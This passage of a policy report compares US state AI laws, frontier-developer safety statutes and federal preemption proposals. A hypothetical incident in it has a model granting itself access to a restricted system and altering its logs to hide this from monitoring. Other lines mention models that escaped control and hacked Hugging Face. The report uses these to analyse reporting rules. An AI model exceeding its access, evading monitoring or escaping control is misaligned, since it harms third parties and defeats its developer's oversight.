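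Industry drafting may make the definitions more alike in a way that suits the companies. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their main products. Common wording would cut legal costs, but the laws would protect fewer children if they left out the assistants that most people use.

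### Therapists, deepfakes and hiring

Several companion chatbot laws also forbid chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals. At least eight states have separate laws on mental health chatbots: Nevada, Utah, Illinois, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. Rhode Island has both kinds, so one conversation there could fall under two state laws. Colorado extends its ban to health care providers, dietitians and lawyers. A company that stops its chatbot from claiming any professional licence should satisfy all of these bans, although some of the mental health laws also restrict what a chatbot may do for a patient.

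Sexual deepfakes are AI-generated images that show real people naked or in sexual acts without their consent. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists deepfake penalties among the subjects of new state laws this spring, and Babwah Brennen names non-consensual intimate images as a subject on which the two parties have moved closer. Laws against sexual deepfakes mostly punish the person who makes or shares the image. Differences in how states define the offence matter little to compliance departments, because a company can use one policy against such images in every state. Congress added a federal crime in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

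Hiring laws place duties on employers and differ more in substance. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in hiring and other employment decisions, and has forbidden AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. New York City has required a yearly independent bias audit of some hiring tools since 2023. Colorado will require notice, explanation and review from January, while Texas's ban on AI discrimination covers only intentional discrimination. A national employer can use one tool in all these places, but it needs the audit for New York City, notices for Illinois and Colorado, and evidence about the tool's outcomes to protect itself in Illinois.

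### Conflict, overlap or accumulation

Most states have no companion chatbot law, and the twelve that Tobey and colleagues compare share most of their duties. The law firm Epstein Becker Green therefore exaggerates the variation on any one subject when it advises companies, in *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026), to plan for "50 different regulatory frameworks".

True conflicts are rare. One is most likely in hiring, where an employer might try to correct a biased result in Illinois by lowering the pass mark for one group. The Texas law forbids such deliberate unequal treatment, but federal law already bars employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex, so Illinois can't be requiring it. The employer can comply in both states by dropping, for every applicant, the question or data that causes the gap. Age checks on chatbots are a more realistic problem because they can clash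 with privacy laws, but a company can usually find a method that meets both duties, at some expense.

The laws on each subject overlap a good deal, which adds little burden when developers can accept following the strictest rule everywhere. The bigger burden is that laws on different subjects add up. A single general-purpose model can act as a companion, give health advice, screen job applicants and help set prices, so its developer has to check it against laws written separately for each use. The developer also has to read every new statute to find out whether it applies, which is hardest for start-ups.

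Careful drafting can reduce that burden without weakening the protections. Colorado's 2026 law does not cover a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets or sets it up for important decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. An employer that adapts the chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the law's duties itself. A developer could still write the prohibition into its terms and ignore customers who break it, but the law does apply to a developer that sells a tool for making important decisions.

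## Frontier AI developers: where state AI laws have converged

Many legislatures were writing separate rules for chatbots and hiring software, but three of them passed nearly the same law for frontier developers. California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 share their main definitions almost word for word, and all three descend from a stricter California bill that never became law.

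### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarizes its main requirements in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill. SB 1047 targeted models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training a model and keep the ability to shut the model down. Before release they would have had to assess its risks and add reasonable safeguards, subject to outside auditing. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen them.

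Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He wrote that California acting alone "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, as long as the rules rested on evidence.

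Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the reasoning was that the state should first collect evidence, because rules written too early may lock in bad policy and rules written too late may leave people exposed. Under this approach, companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and officials check the claims.

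Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. Like that bill, the new law singles out models by their size, the feature he had criticised. The legislature conceded in the text of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. The biggest change from the vetoed bill was in how much the law required of the companies it covered.

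SB 53 itself lost several provisions in its last months. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology companies lobbied to weaken it. The committee's July 2025 version, including the amendments it proposed, shows what went:

- **Shutdown.** The July version only required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down. The signed law doesn't mention it.
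- **Audits.** The July version required yearly outside audits from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The signed law requires none.
- **Stolen models.** The July version treated any theft of a model's weights as a reportable incident. Under the signed law, a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.
- **Internal use.** Developers would have published their assessments of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. They now send the state a confidential summary.

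The signed law broadened the July version's definition of a catastrophe by lowering the threshold from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

### New York rewrites its law and Illinois adds to it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before Newsom signed SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet acted on it. The bill as passed required safety protocols before release and yearly safety reviews, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, she objected to broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

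New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repeals the original article and replaces it with a text based on California's. The preamble also copies California's list of AI's benefits, which includes advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, changing only "climate science" to "climate modeling".

New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. That office can write rules, including new reporting requirements. Neither California nor Illinois gave an agency such broad power to add duties.

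Illinois legislators started from California's text too. An early bill, SB 3312, copied even the plan for a public computing cluster, renaming CalCompute as ILCompute. The bill that passed, SB 315, began in 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory lending, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment on 11 May 2026 that replaced the whole text. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the Senate passed the amended bill 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Eleven Republicans were among the sponsors. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

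The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its definitions and most of its whistleblower rules from California's law, takes its 72-hour deadline, penalties and duty to register from New York's, and adds audits.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
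| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Firms with the heavier duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes, on ten topics | Yes, on the same ten, "in detail" | Yes, on the same ten |
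| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, plus a share of running costs | Every year, plus a share of running costs |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation and an anonymous internal channel | Nothing in the act | Ban on retaliation and an anonymous internal channel |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

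All three laws also limit catastrophic risk to harm that occurs in one of three ways. A model may give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision. Or it may escape the control of its developer or user. The laws do not cover ordinary harms, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice to one patient.

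Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report about each new model and report incidents, but each state's main penalty clause names only large frontier developers. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a model above the computing threshold would have to report an incident, but apparently could not be fined under that clause for failing to do so.

Having similar state laws saves a developer the most work on its framework. New York and California have nearly the same requirements for frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls "identical". California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A vague document might therefore satisfy California but not New York. A developer can avoid this problem by writing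 one detailed framework.

### One incident, three deadlines

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue uses its newest model to maintain the company's software. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, engineers find that the model gave itself access to a restricted system and altered its activity logs to hide this from the company's monitoring. It did so during ordinary work, not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and the engineers conclude that the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was injured, but this is a critical safety incident under all three laws, whose definitions cover models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

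The company must report to New York's new office and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general by 9 a.m. on Thursday 9 March, and to California's Office of Emergency Services by 21 March. One short report should satisfy all four offices if it gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the event involved internal use. The company could send it to all of them on the Thursday.

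The deadlines may not run from the same moment, though. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin once the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, and a company might argue that it discovers an incident only when its investigation ends. If its engineers had strong suspicions on 6 March and proof on 20 March, the company could already be eleven days late in New York and Illinois when California's 15 days began.

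If the model had instead broken into a hospital's network and put patients at imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws would require its developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A company that applied California's ordinary deadline everywhere would risk a penalty of up to $1 million in each of the other two states, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

No state would tell the public about this particular incident. The reports are exempt from all three states' public records laws, and the agencies will publish only anonymised summaries once a year. If the company changed its framework as a result, it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The California and Illinois laws would both protect a safety team member who believed managers were hiding the incident and reported it to either state's attorney general, but New York's act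 has no such protection.

If foreign spies had copied the model's weights that same morning and nobody had been physically hurt, the developer would not have to report it to any of the three states. A model that broke out and hacked another company, as OpenAI's did in 2026, would count as an incident only if it injured someone, caused a catastrophe on the scale the laws define, or deceived its developer in the way described above. The states have converged on a definition that leaves out some of the events a regulator would most want to know about. Singer and colleagues list better reporting of serious incidents among the changes California still needs to make.

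### The audits that came back

California's law gives the state no routine way to check whether a developer follows its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

The Illinois audits start two years earlier than those in the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have. The developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may require it to read them on site without taking notes. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a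 summary and a redacted copy of the report.

These audits do not restore what SB 1047 would have required. The auditor checks whether a developer does what the law and its own framework require, but need not test the model or judge whether the framework is strict enough. A company that set its danger threshold very high could pass every year. None of the three states requires outside testing of models. A developer must only disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in its risk assessments, and could report that they were not involved. Still, an auditor with access to internal records could catch a developer that skipped specific tests it had promised to run.

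### Complying through a federal rule

All three laws contain a clause that lets a developer follow a federal standard in place of state requirements. A state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own rules. A developer then declares that it will comply by meeting that standard. The state treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the standard, and treats any failure to meet it as a violation of state law. Because the clauses include guidance, an otherwise voluntary federal document could become enforceable against a developer that chose this route.

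In California and New York the clause covers only incident reporting, so a developer would still owe both states a framework and a report on each new model. New York must also receive a copy of every federal incident report at the same time as federal authorities do. Illinois's clause covers the entire act, but the federal standard must be similar to the act as a whole and must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in the act.

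Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents to a federal agency within ten days but did not require audits. California could accept that, because its own limit is fifteen days. New York probably could not, because its limit is 72 hours. Illinois would refuse because the deadline is too long and there is no audit requirement. If Congress instead required reports within 72 hours, published frameworks and strict yearly audits, a developer could satisfy Illinois by complying with the federal law alone and would no longer have to file incident reports in California.

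Congress has not yet passed such a law. Under the clauses, it could end most of the duplication by matching the states' requirements, without displacing any state law. Illinois's condition makes this harder, because a federal law without audits would leave the Illinois audits in place. The clauses would not stop Congress from preempting the state laws outright.

### Why this took months

Illinois's governor signed its frontier AI law nine months after California's was signed. Breach notification laws took fifteen years to spread, but that comparison is a little unfair to them, since most states had acted within about six years and only three have frontier laws. But New York repealed its own legislature's text to match California's, which is a stronger kind of convergence than a state with no statute copying a neighbour's.

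The small number of companies involved probably explains much of the speed. Unlike breach laws or Colorado's automated-decision law, a frontier law applies to hardly any local businesses, so few firms in Illinois had a reason to fight the bill, which helps explain the 110 to 0 vote.

The companies the laws do cover had less to fear from SB 53 than from SB 1047. California's legislature noted in SB 53's findings that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

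Governors also sped up this convergence. Newsom's veto showed what he would refuse, and Hochul agreed to sign in exchange for a text close to the one he had accepted. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. No governor did as much to spread California's data breach law, which other states took up after the ChoicePoint scandal.

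The threat of federal preemption may have given states another reason to align their laws. MultiState (October 2025) suggested that aligned laws in California and New York could better withstand preemption attempts, since opponents could less easily complain of a patchwork. Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon after President Trump's order against state AI laws. It is hard to tell how much the order influenced her, because her memorandum gave a different reason, the vagueness of the original bill. Pritzker was more direct about Washington, saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

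### Massachusetts, Michigan and Utah

When AEI published its survey in October 2026, only three states had enacted frontier laws. Massachusetts, whose bill had moved towards California's text, and Michigan were not among them. Utah's bill failed this year, but Doug Fiefia plans to bring it back. If enacted, it would be the first copy of the template in a Republican-led state, and so the best test of whether the template can spread the way breach notification laws did.

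A fourth state has less reason to hurry than states had after ChoicePoint at first warned only Californians about its data breach. Anyone can read the framework that a developer publishes online for California, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws already amount to "a de facto national compliance standard". But incident reports are confidential. New York's office can choose to share them with other governmental entities, but a state such as Utah has no right to receive them. A state that wants to learn of serious incidents directly still needs its own law.

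### How the three laws could drift apart

Lawyers disagree about how similar the laws now are. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized", while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's version "another unique state standard". The first description seems more accurate. Every difference in the table is either a matter of degree or an extra duty, so a developer that reports within 72 hours, registers where required and undergoes the Illinois audit should satisfy all three states. Their requirements don't conflict the way California's and Massachusetts's rules on breach letters do.

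But the privacy laws also looked alike at first, and the frontier laws could diverge in several ways. New York's office can add reporting duties without new legislation. Three agencies will decide what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means, two of which manage emergencies while the third regulates banks and insurers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. If California's legislature then changed the threshold of 10^26 operations and the other states did not, the same model could be a frontier model in Illinois but not in California.

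## Will Congress or the courts displace state AI laws?

The three frontier laws could diverge through the states' own choices, but the federal government could also displace them, along with many other state AI laws. Congress can preempt them by statute, and judges can strike down any that conflict with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. So far, Congress has passed no law aimed at displacing state AI laws, and judges have struck down individual laws because of what those laws required. President Trump's campaign against state AI laws has mainly made state politicians more cautious.

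### How the moratorium failed

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd rule excludes provisions that are not mainly about taxes or spending. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. States would have had to comply with it to receive money from a federal broadband programme, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

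Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, and then withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because even Cruz voted to strike it once the compromise collapsed. The vote is better evidence that senators would not cancel state laws without replacing them.

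Marsha Blackburn herself later supported a form of preemption. Her office outlined a federal law that would require large frontier developers to write protocols for catastrophic risk and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also preempt state rules on how those developers manage that risk.

### The bills of 2026

Since the moratorium failed, the main proposals in Congress have included federal duties for AI developers, and the most recent ones would leave stronger state laws in place.

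| Proposal | What it would require of developers | What it would do to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nothing | Bar enforcement for ten years |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Duties on catastrophic risk | Preempt laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, with outside verification for the largest firms | Preempt state rules on the same subjects |
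| Senate draft reported in September 2026 | A duty of care, with federal power to block unsafe models | Override state AI laws |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised in November 2026 | Evaluations, with federal power to block dangerous models | Leave stronger laws in force |
| MONITOR Act, late 2026 | Federal approval before release | Leave stronger laws in force |
| SAFE AI Act, draft of late 2026 | Binding safety standards and government testers inside companies | Leave stronger laws in force |

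The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate model development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *US Federal* that laws on companion chatbots would survive, because the draft spared general laws and did not apply once a company had deployed a model. The three frontier laws might not have survived. Trahan's office said the draft would also preempt a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

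Even with its three-year limit, the draft would have prevented Illinois from enforcing its first two years of audits if Congress had enacted it at the end of 2026. Industry, labour and civil society groups opposed the draft, and Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law.

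### Does the FRONTIER Act still override state law?

Whether Congress would displace state AI laws depends on the version of the bill. The one Obernolte introduced in July, H.R. 9925, would override state law. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. Despite the word "new", the clause appears to cover existing laws too. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of its targets, and governors had signed all three by the end of July.

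Trahan's November revision would leave stronger state laws in force (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Obernolte has not formally joined that version, though Trahan says the two are still talking. The version that does have a Republican sponsor would override the state frontier laws.

The July version would have given developers stricter duties than the states do on several points. Under the three state laws, a developer does not have to report that spies copied a model's weights if nobody was hurt. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. It also counts any loss of control of a model, so it would probably have covered the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face. The maximum penalty for failing to report would be $1 million per day for each violation, compared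 with $1 million in total for a first violation under the state laws.

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer followed its own framework. The federal verifier would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Under that test, a developer that expects its model to cure diseases could justify taking a larger risk.

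A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. None of the three states has given its officials such power.

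The federal bill would cover some companies that the state laws exempt, and vice versa. A start-up that earned $60 million over three years and spent $1.5 billion on AI would have to publish a framework and undergo audits under the federal bill, but would be exempt from both requirements in the states because its annual revenue is below $500 million. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $800 million on AI over three years would have those duties in the states but not under the federal bill. If section 9 removed the state duties, the second company would have no legal duty to publish a framework.

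The bill would also let the new regulator raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Developers keep getting more ability from less computing power, so a dangerous model might one day need fewer than 10^26 operations. Congress would then have to amend the law to cover it, and states might be unable to fill the gap, because section 9 protects AI developers in general. The strongest objection to the July bill's preemption clause is that the federal rules would be tougher at first, but only the federal government could keep them tough.

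In a statement published by Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed the bill because it would replace fifty state regimes with uniform standards. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, also supported it. He argued in a press release on Capitol Releases that lawmakers cannot write perfect rules for a technology that changes so fast, and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would work better.

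In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the July bill's audits and enforcement powers but objected to its preemption of state law. The group also pointed out that employees would have no way to report violations of the federal rules. California's and Illinois's bans on retaliating against whistleblowers might survive, since section 9 does not list that subject.

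In return, the July bill gave any state attorney general the option to receive incident reports and sue developers for penalties under the federal law. Utah could learn of serious incidents this way without passing a frontier law of its own.

### What the two parties now agree on

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were reportedly negotiating what seems to be the same bill, and in October it was still far from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The same article reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee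 responsible for most technology bills, supported a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue.

Letting the federal government stop a dangerous AI model now has support in both parties, so preemption is the harder dispute. In its March framework, the White House wanted Congress to remove state laws that impose "undue burdens" but let states keep their fraud laws, their control over where companies build data centres, and their own decisions about using AI in policing and schools, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

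The proposals from late 2026 are stricter with developers and more generous to states. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would go further by making developers liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions. It would also let federal officials limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research.

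Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. Shakeel Hashim considers this delay the bill's biggest problem. Leaving state laws in place would reduce the damage because California, New York and Illinois could keep enforcing theirs while federal officials wrote the new standards. A preemptive bill with the same delay would repeat the mistake of the 2017 vehicle bills.

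### The president's order

In early December 2025 Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. President Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December. Without a statute to rely on, he told several parts of the government to use the powers they already had:

- **Lawsuits.** The Justice Department had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws, for example as burdens on interstate commerce.
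- **Funding.** The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state AI laws and deny the listed states some of the money in the federal broadband programme. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- **Disclosure rules.** The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
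- **Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

The funding condition revives the approach the Senate had rejected five months earlier. Its legal basis is weak because Congress controls federal spending and decides what conditions states must meet to receive a grant. The condition also depends on the Commerce Department's list, which was three months late by June. Until the department names a state's law, the order gives officials no basis for withholding the broadband money from that state.

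When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules for internet providers, it also tried to stop states from adopting their own. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected that part of the repeal because the agency had given up its own authority to regulate the subject. Congress has never clearly given the FCC authority over AI models, so an FCC disclosure standard that displaced SB 53 would probably face the same objection.

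The FTC's theory is that a state forces a company to deceive its customers if it makes the company adjust a model's truthful answers to avoid bias. A company could avoid deceiving customers by telling them about the adjustment. The theory also has little to do with frontier laws, which require developers to publish documents, not to change a model's answers.

The order has had more effect on legislators than on the law. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits it with the retreat on AI legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but Texas passed its milder law in June 2025, six months before the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, and Illinois added audit requirements the following summer. Fewer states passed AI laws in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but some of the drop may be because Texas and three other states hold no regular session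 in even-numbered years.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 the White House instead persuaded leading AI companies to sign voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The administration's task force then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins.

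A voluntary agreement between the president and private companies is not federal law, so it does not preempt state law. A company that signed it must still send its incident reports to New York and California. If a company dropped its auditor, officials could not penalize it under the agreement, but Illinois could seek up to $1 million once its audit requirement begins in 2028.

The accord may still weaken the case for new state laws, because legislators could reasonably question the need for audits that companies have already promised. The accord resembles the vehicle safety agency's voluntary guidance on self-driving cars, except that the White House has set a deadline and is watching a handful of companies closely. But a new president could abandon it as quickly as President Trump revoked President Biden's reporting order.

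### What the lawsuits have decided

xAI's suit against Colorado is the best test so far of whether companies and the Justice Department can defeat a state AI law together. The department claimed that the state's 2024 law on automated decisions violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The reasoning behind such a claim is that a company that must prevent unequal outcomes between groups may have to treat individuals differently because of their race or sex.

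Colorado replaced the law soon after a federal court temporarily blocked it, so no judge has ruled on whether it was constitutional, and the case set no precedent against similar laws in other states. The replacement dropped the duty to prevent discriminatory outcomes, which removed most of what an equal protection claim could challenge. xAI got much of what it wanted from the legislature without winning in court. The company has also sued Minnesota.

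The equal protection theory could threaten other laws on biased software, such as Illinois's ban on hiring tools with a discriminatory effect. It is almost useless against a frontier AI law, because a developer can publish a safety plan without treating anyone differently by race. A dormant Commerce Clause challenge is only slightly stronger now that the Supreme Court has upheld California's pork law.

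Free speech is a better argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that part of a California social media law probably violated the First Amendment. The law made companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and the judges objected that this forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A frontier framework is closer to ordinary product safety information, because it mostly describes tests and security measures. But a developer must also publish the thresholds it uses to decide when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and it could argue that these too are opinions on a controversial subject.

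Existing federal statutes can also override state AI laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to block or label deceptive AI-generated election content. The judge relied on Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Developers would find it harder to defend a chatbot's answers under Section 230, since their own model generates the text.

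Lawsuits are a poor way to get a single national rulebook, even when companies win them. A ruling against one provision in California leaves New York's law standing, and California can pass a new version that avoids the problem. Each case may remove a few badly drafted requirements, and the state laws that remain will be harder to challenge.

### Why AI bills might not fail like the earlier ones

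Federal bills on data breaches, privacy and vehicles all won committee votes, and some passed the House, but none became law. AI bills face two of the same obstacles. States with strict laws resist giving them up, and lawmakers distrust promises of future federal rules.

Other obstacles are smaller than they were for privacy. Privacy bills repeatedly stalled over whether individuals could sue companies. None of the state frontier laws gives individuals that right, so Congress could replace them without taking it from anyone. Congress would also be displacing three state laws, compared with more than twenty for privacy. Some of the affected companies, including OpenAI, are asking for federal regulation. Incidents such as the Hugging Face hack also give Congress a more urgent reason to act than compliance costs did.

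President Trump has also ordered the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, which no president did over breach notification laws. The order makes preemption a priority for his administration, but it may have made a deal in Congress harder to reach. Democrats who might have accepted a federal ceiling in exchange for strong rules have reason to doubt that this administration would enforce those rules.

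Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and every pending bill lapses when the new Congress begins in January. Hashim and Irwin reported in October that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through a preemption bill in the weeks before the handover, but none had passed by early December.

From January, Democratic committee chairs can refuse to advance a bill that only cancels state AI laws, and President Trump can veto one that regulates AI without preempting those laws. Under the obvious compromise, which resembles the July FRONTIER Act, Republicans would accept federal power to halt a dangerous model and Democrats would give up the three state frontier laws. Democrats now have less reason to accept those terms. Trahan has already moved away from them, and a large share of House Democrats come from California, New York and Illinois and would be voting to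 cancel their own states' laws.

A narrow law of this kind is still much more likely than a broad one. The June draft and the July bill would both have left most state laws on chatbots and hiring software in place, and a Democratic Congress is unlikely to go further than either. The companies most affected by those laws will probably have to keep fighting them in court and in state legislatures.

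## Do state technology laws change what companies do?

Who regulates AI matters only if regulation changes what companies do. A company can respond to a state technology law in four ways. It may disclose something it would have kept private, spend more on preventing harm, or produce the required documents and change nothing else. Or it may leave the state or withhold a product there.

### Breach laws: clear disclosure, a modest drop in harm

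In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint at first warned only its data breach victims in California, the only ones covered by a breach notification law. This is strong evidence that such laws cause disclosure.

Showing that disclosure reduces harm is much harder. A warning letter helps only if the recipient acts on it. In the blog post *Evaluating Data Breach Disclosure Laws* (2011), policy researcher Sasha Romanosky asked readers whether they had checked their credit history, closed an account or done nothing after receiving such letters.

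*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), the best-known study of the question, used identity theft reports that consumers made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because states passed their laws in different years, the study could compare changes in identity theft between states that had just passed a law and states that had not. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. The paper estimates that breaches caused at most 35 percent of known identity theft, so total identity theft would fall by about 2 percent.

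The effect is small and the finding is fragile. In 2008, with fewer years of data, the same team found no evidence that the laws reduced identity theft. The reports are also a rough measure, because victims rarely know which company lost their data, and a law may lead more people to report identity theft by making them more aware of it. Companies that notified customers in every state after a breach would also have helped people in states without a law, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

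Aniket Kesari, a legal scholar, later used the same federal data, from 2000 onwards, to compare states that passed a breach notification law with a weighted mix of other states, according to Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*. Kesari objects to treating the laws as if they were all the same. They differ in whether a company must tell regulators, whether people can sue and how much risk triggers a notice, so an average may combine laws that work with laws that don't. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of the laws' effectiveness "far from settled".

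The evidence that breach laws led companies to invest in security comes mostly from security officers. Researchers at Berkeley interviewed seven of them in depth. Schneier's *Security-Breach Notification Laws* quotes the researchers' conclusion that having to notify the public led organisations to adopt stronger security standards, even if customers ignored the letters. The officers said the laws had helped them introduce encryption and tighter controls on who could see data. That is plausible, since encrypting data usually removes the duty to notify.

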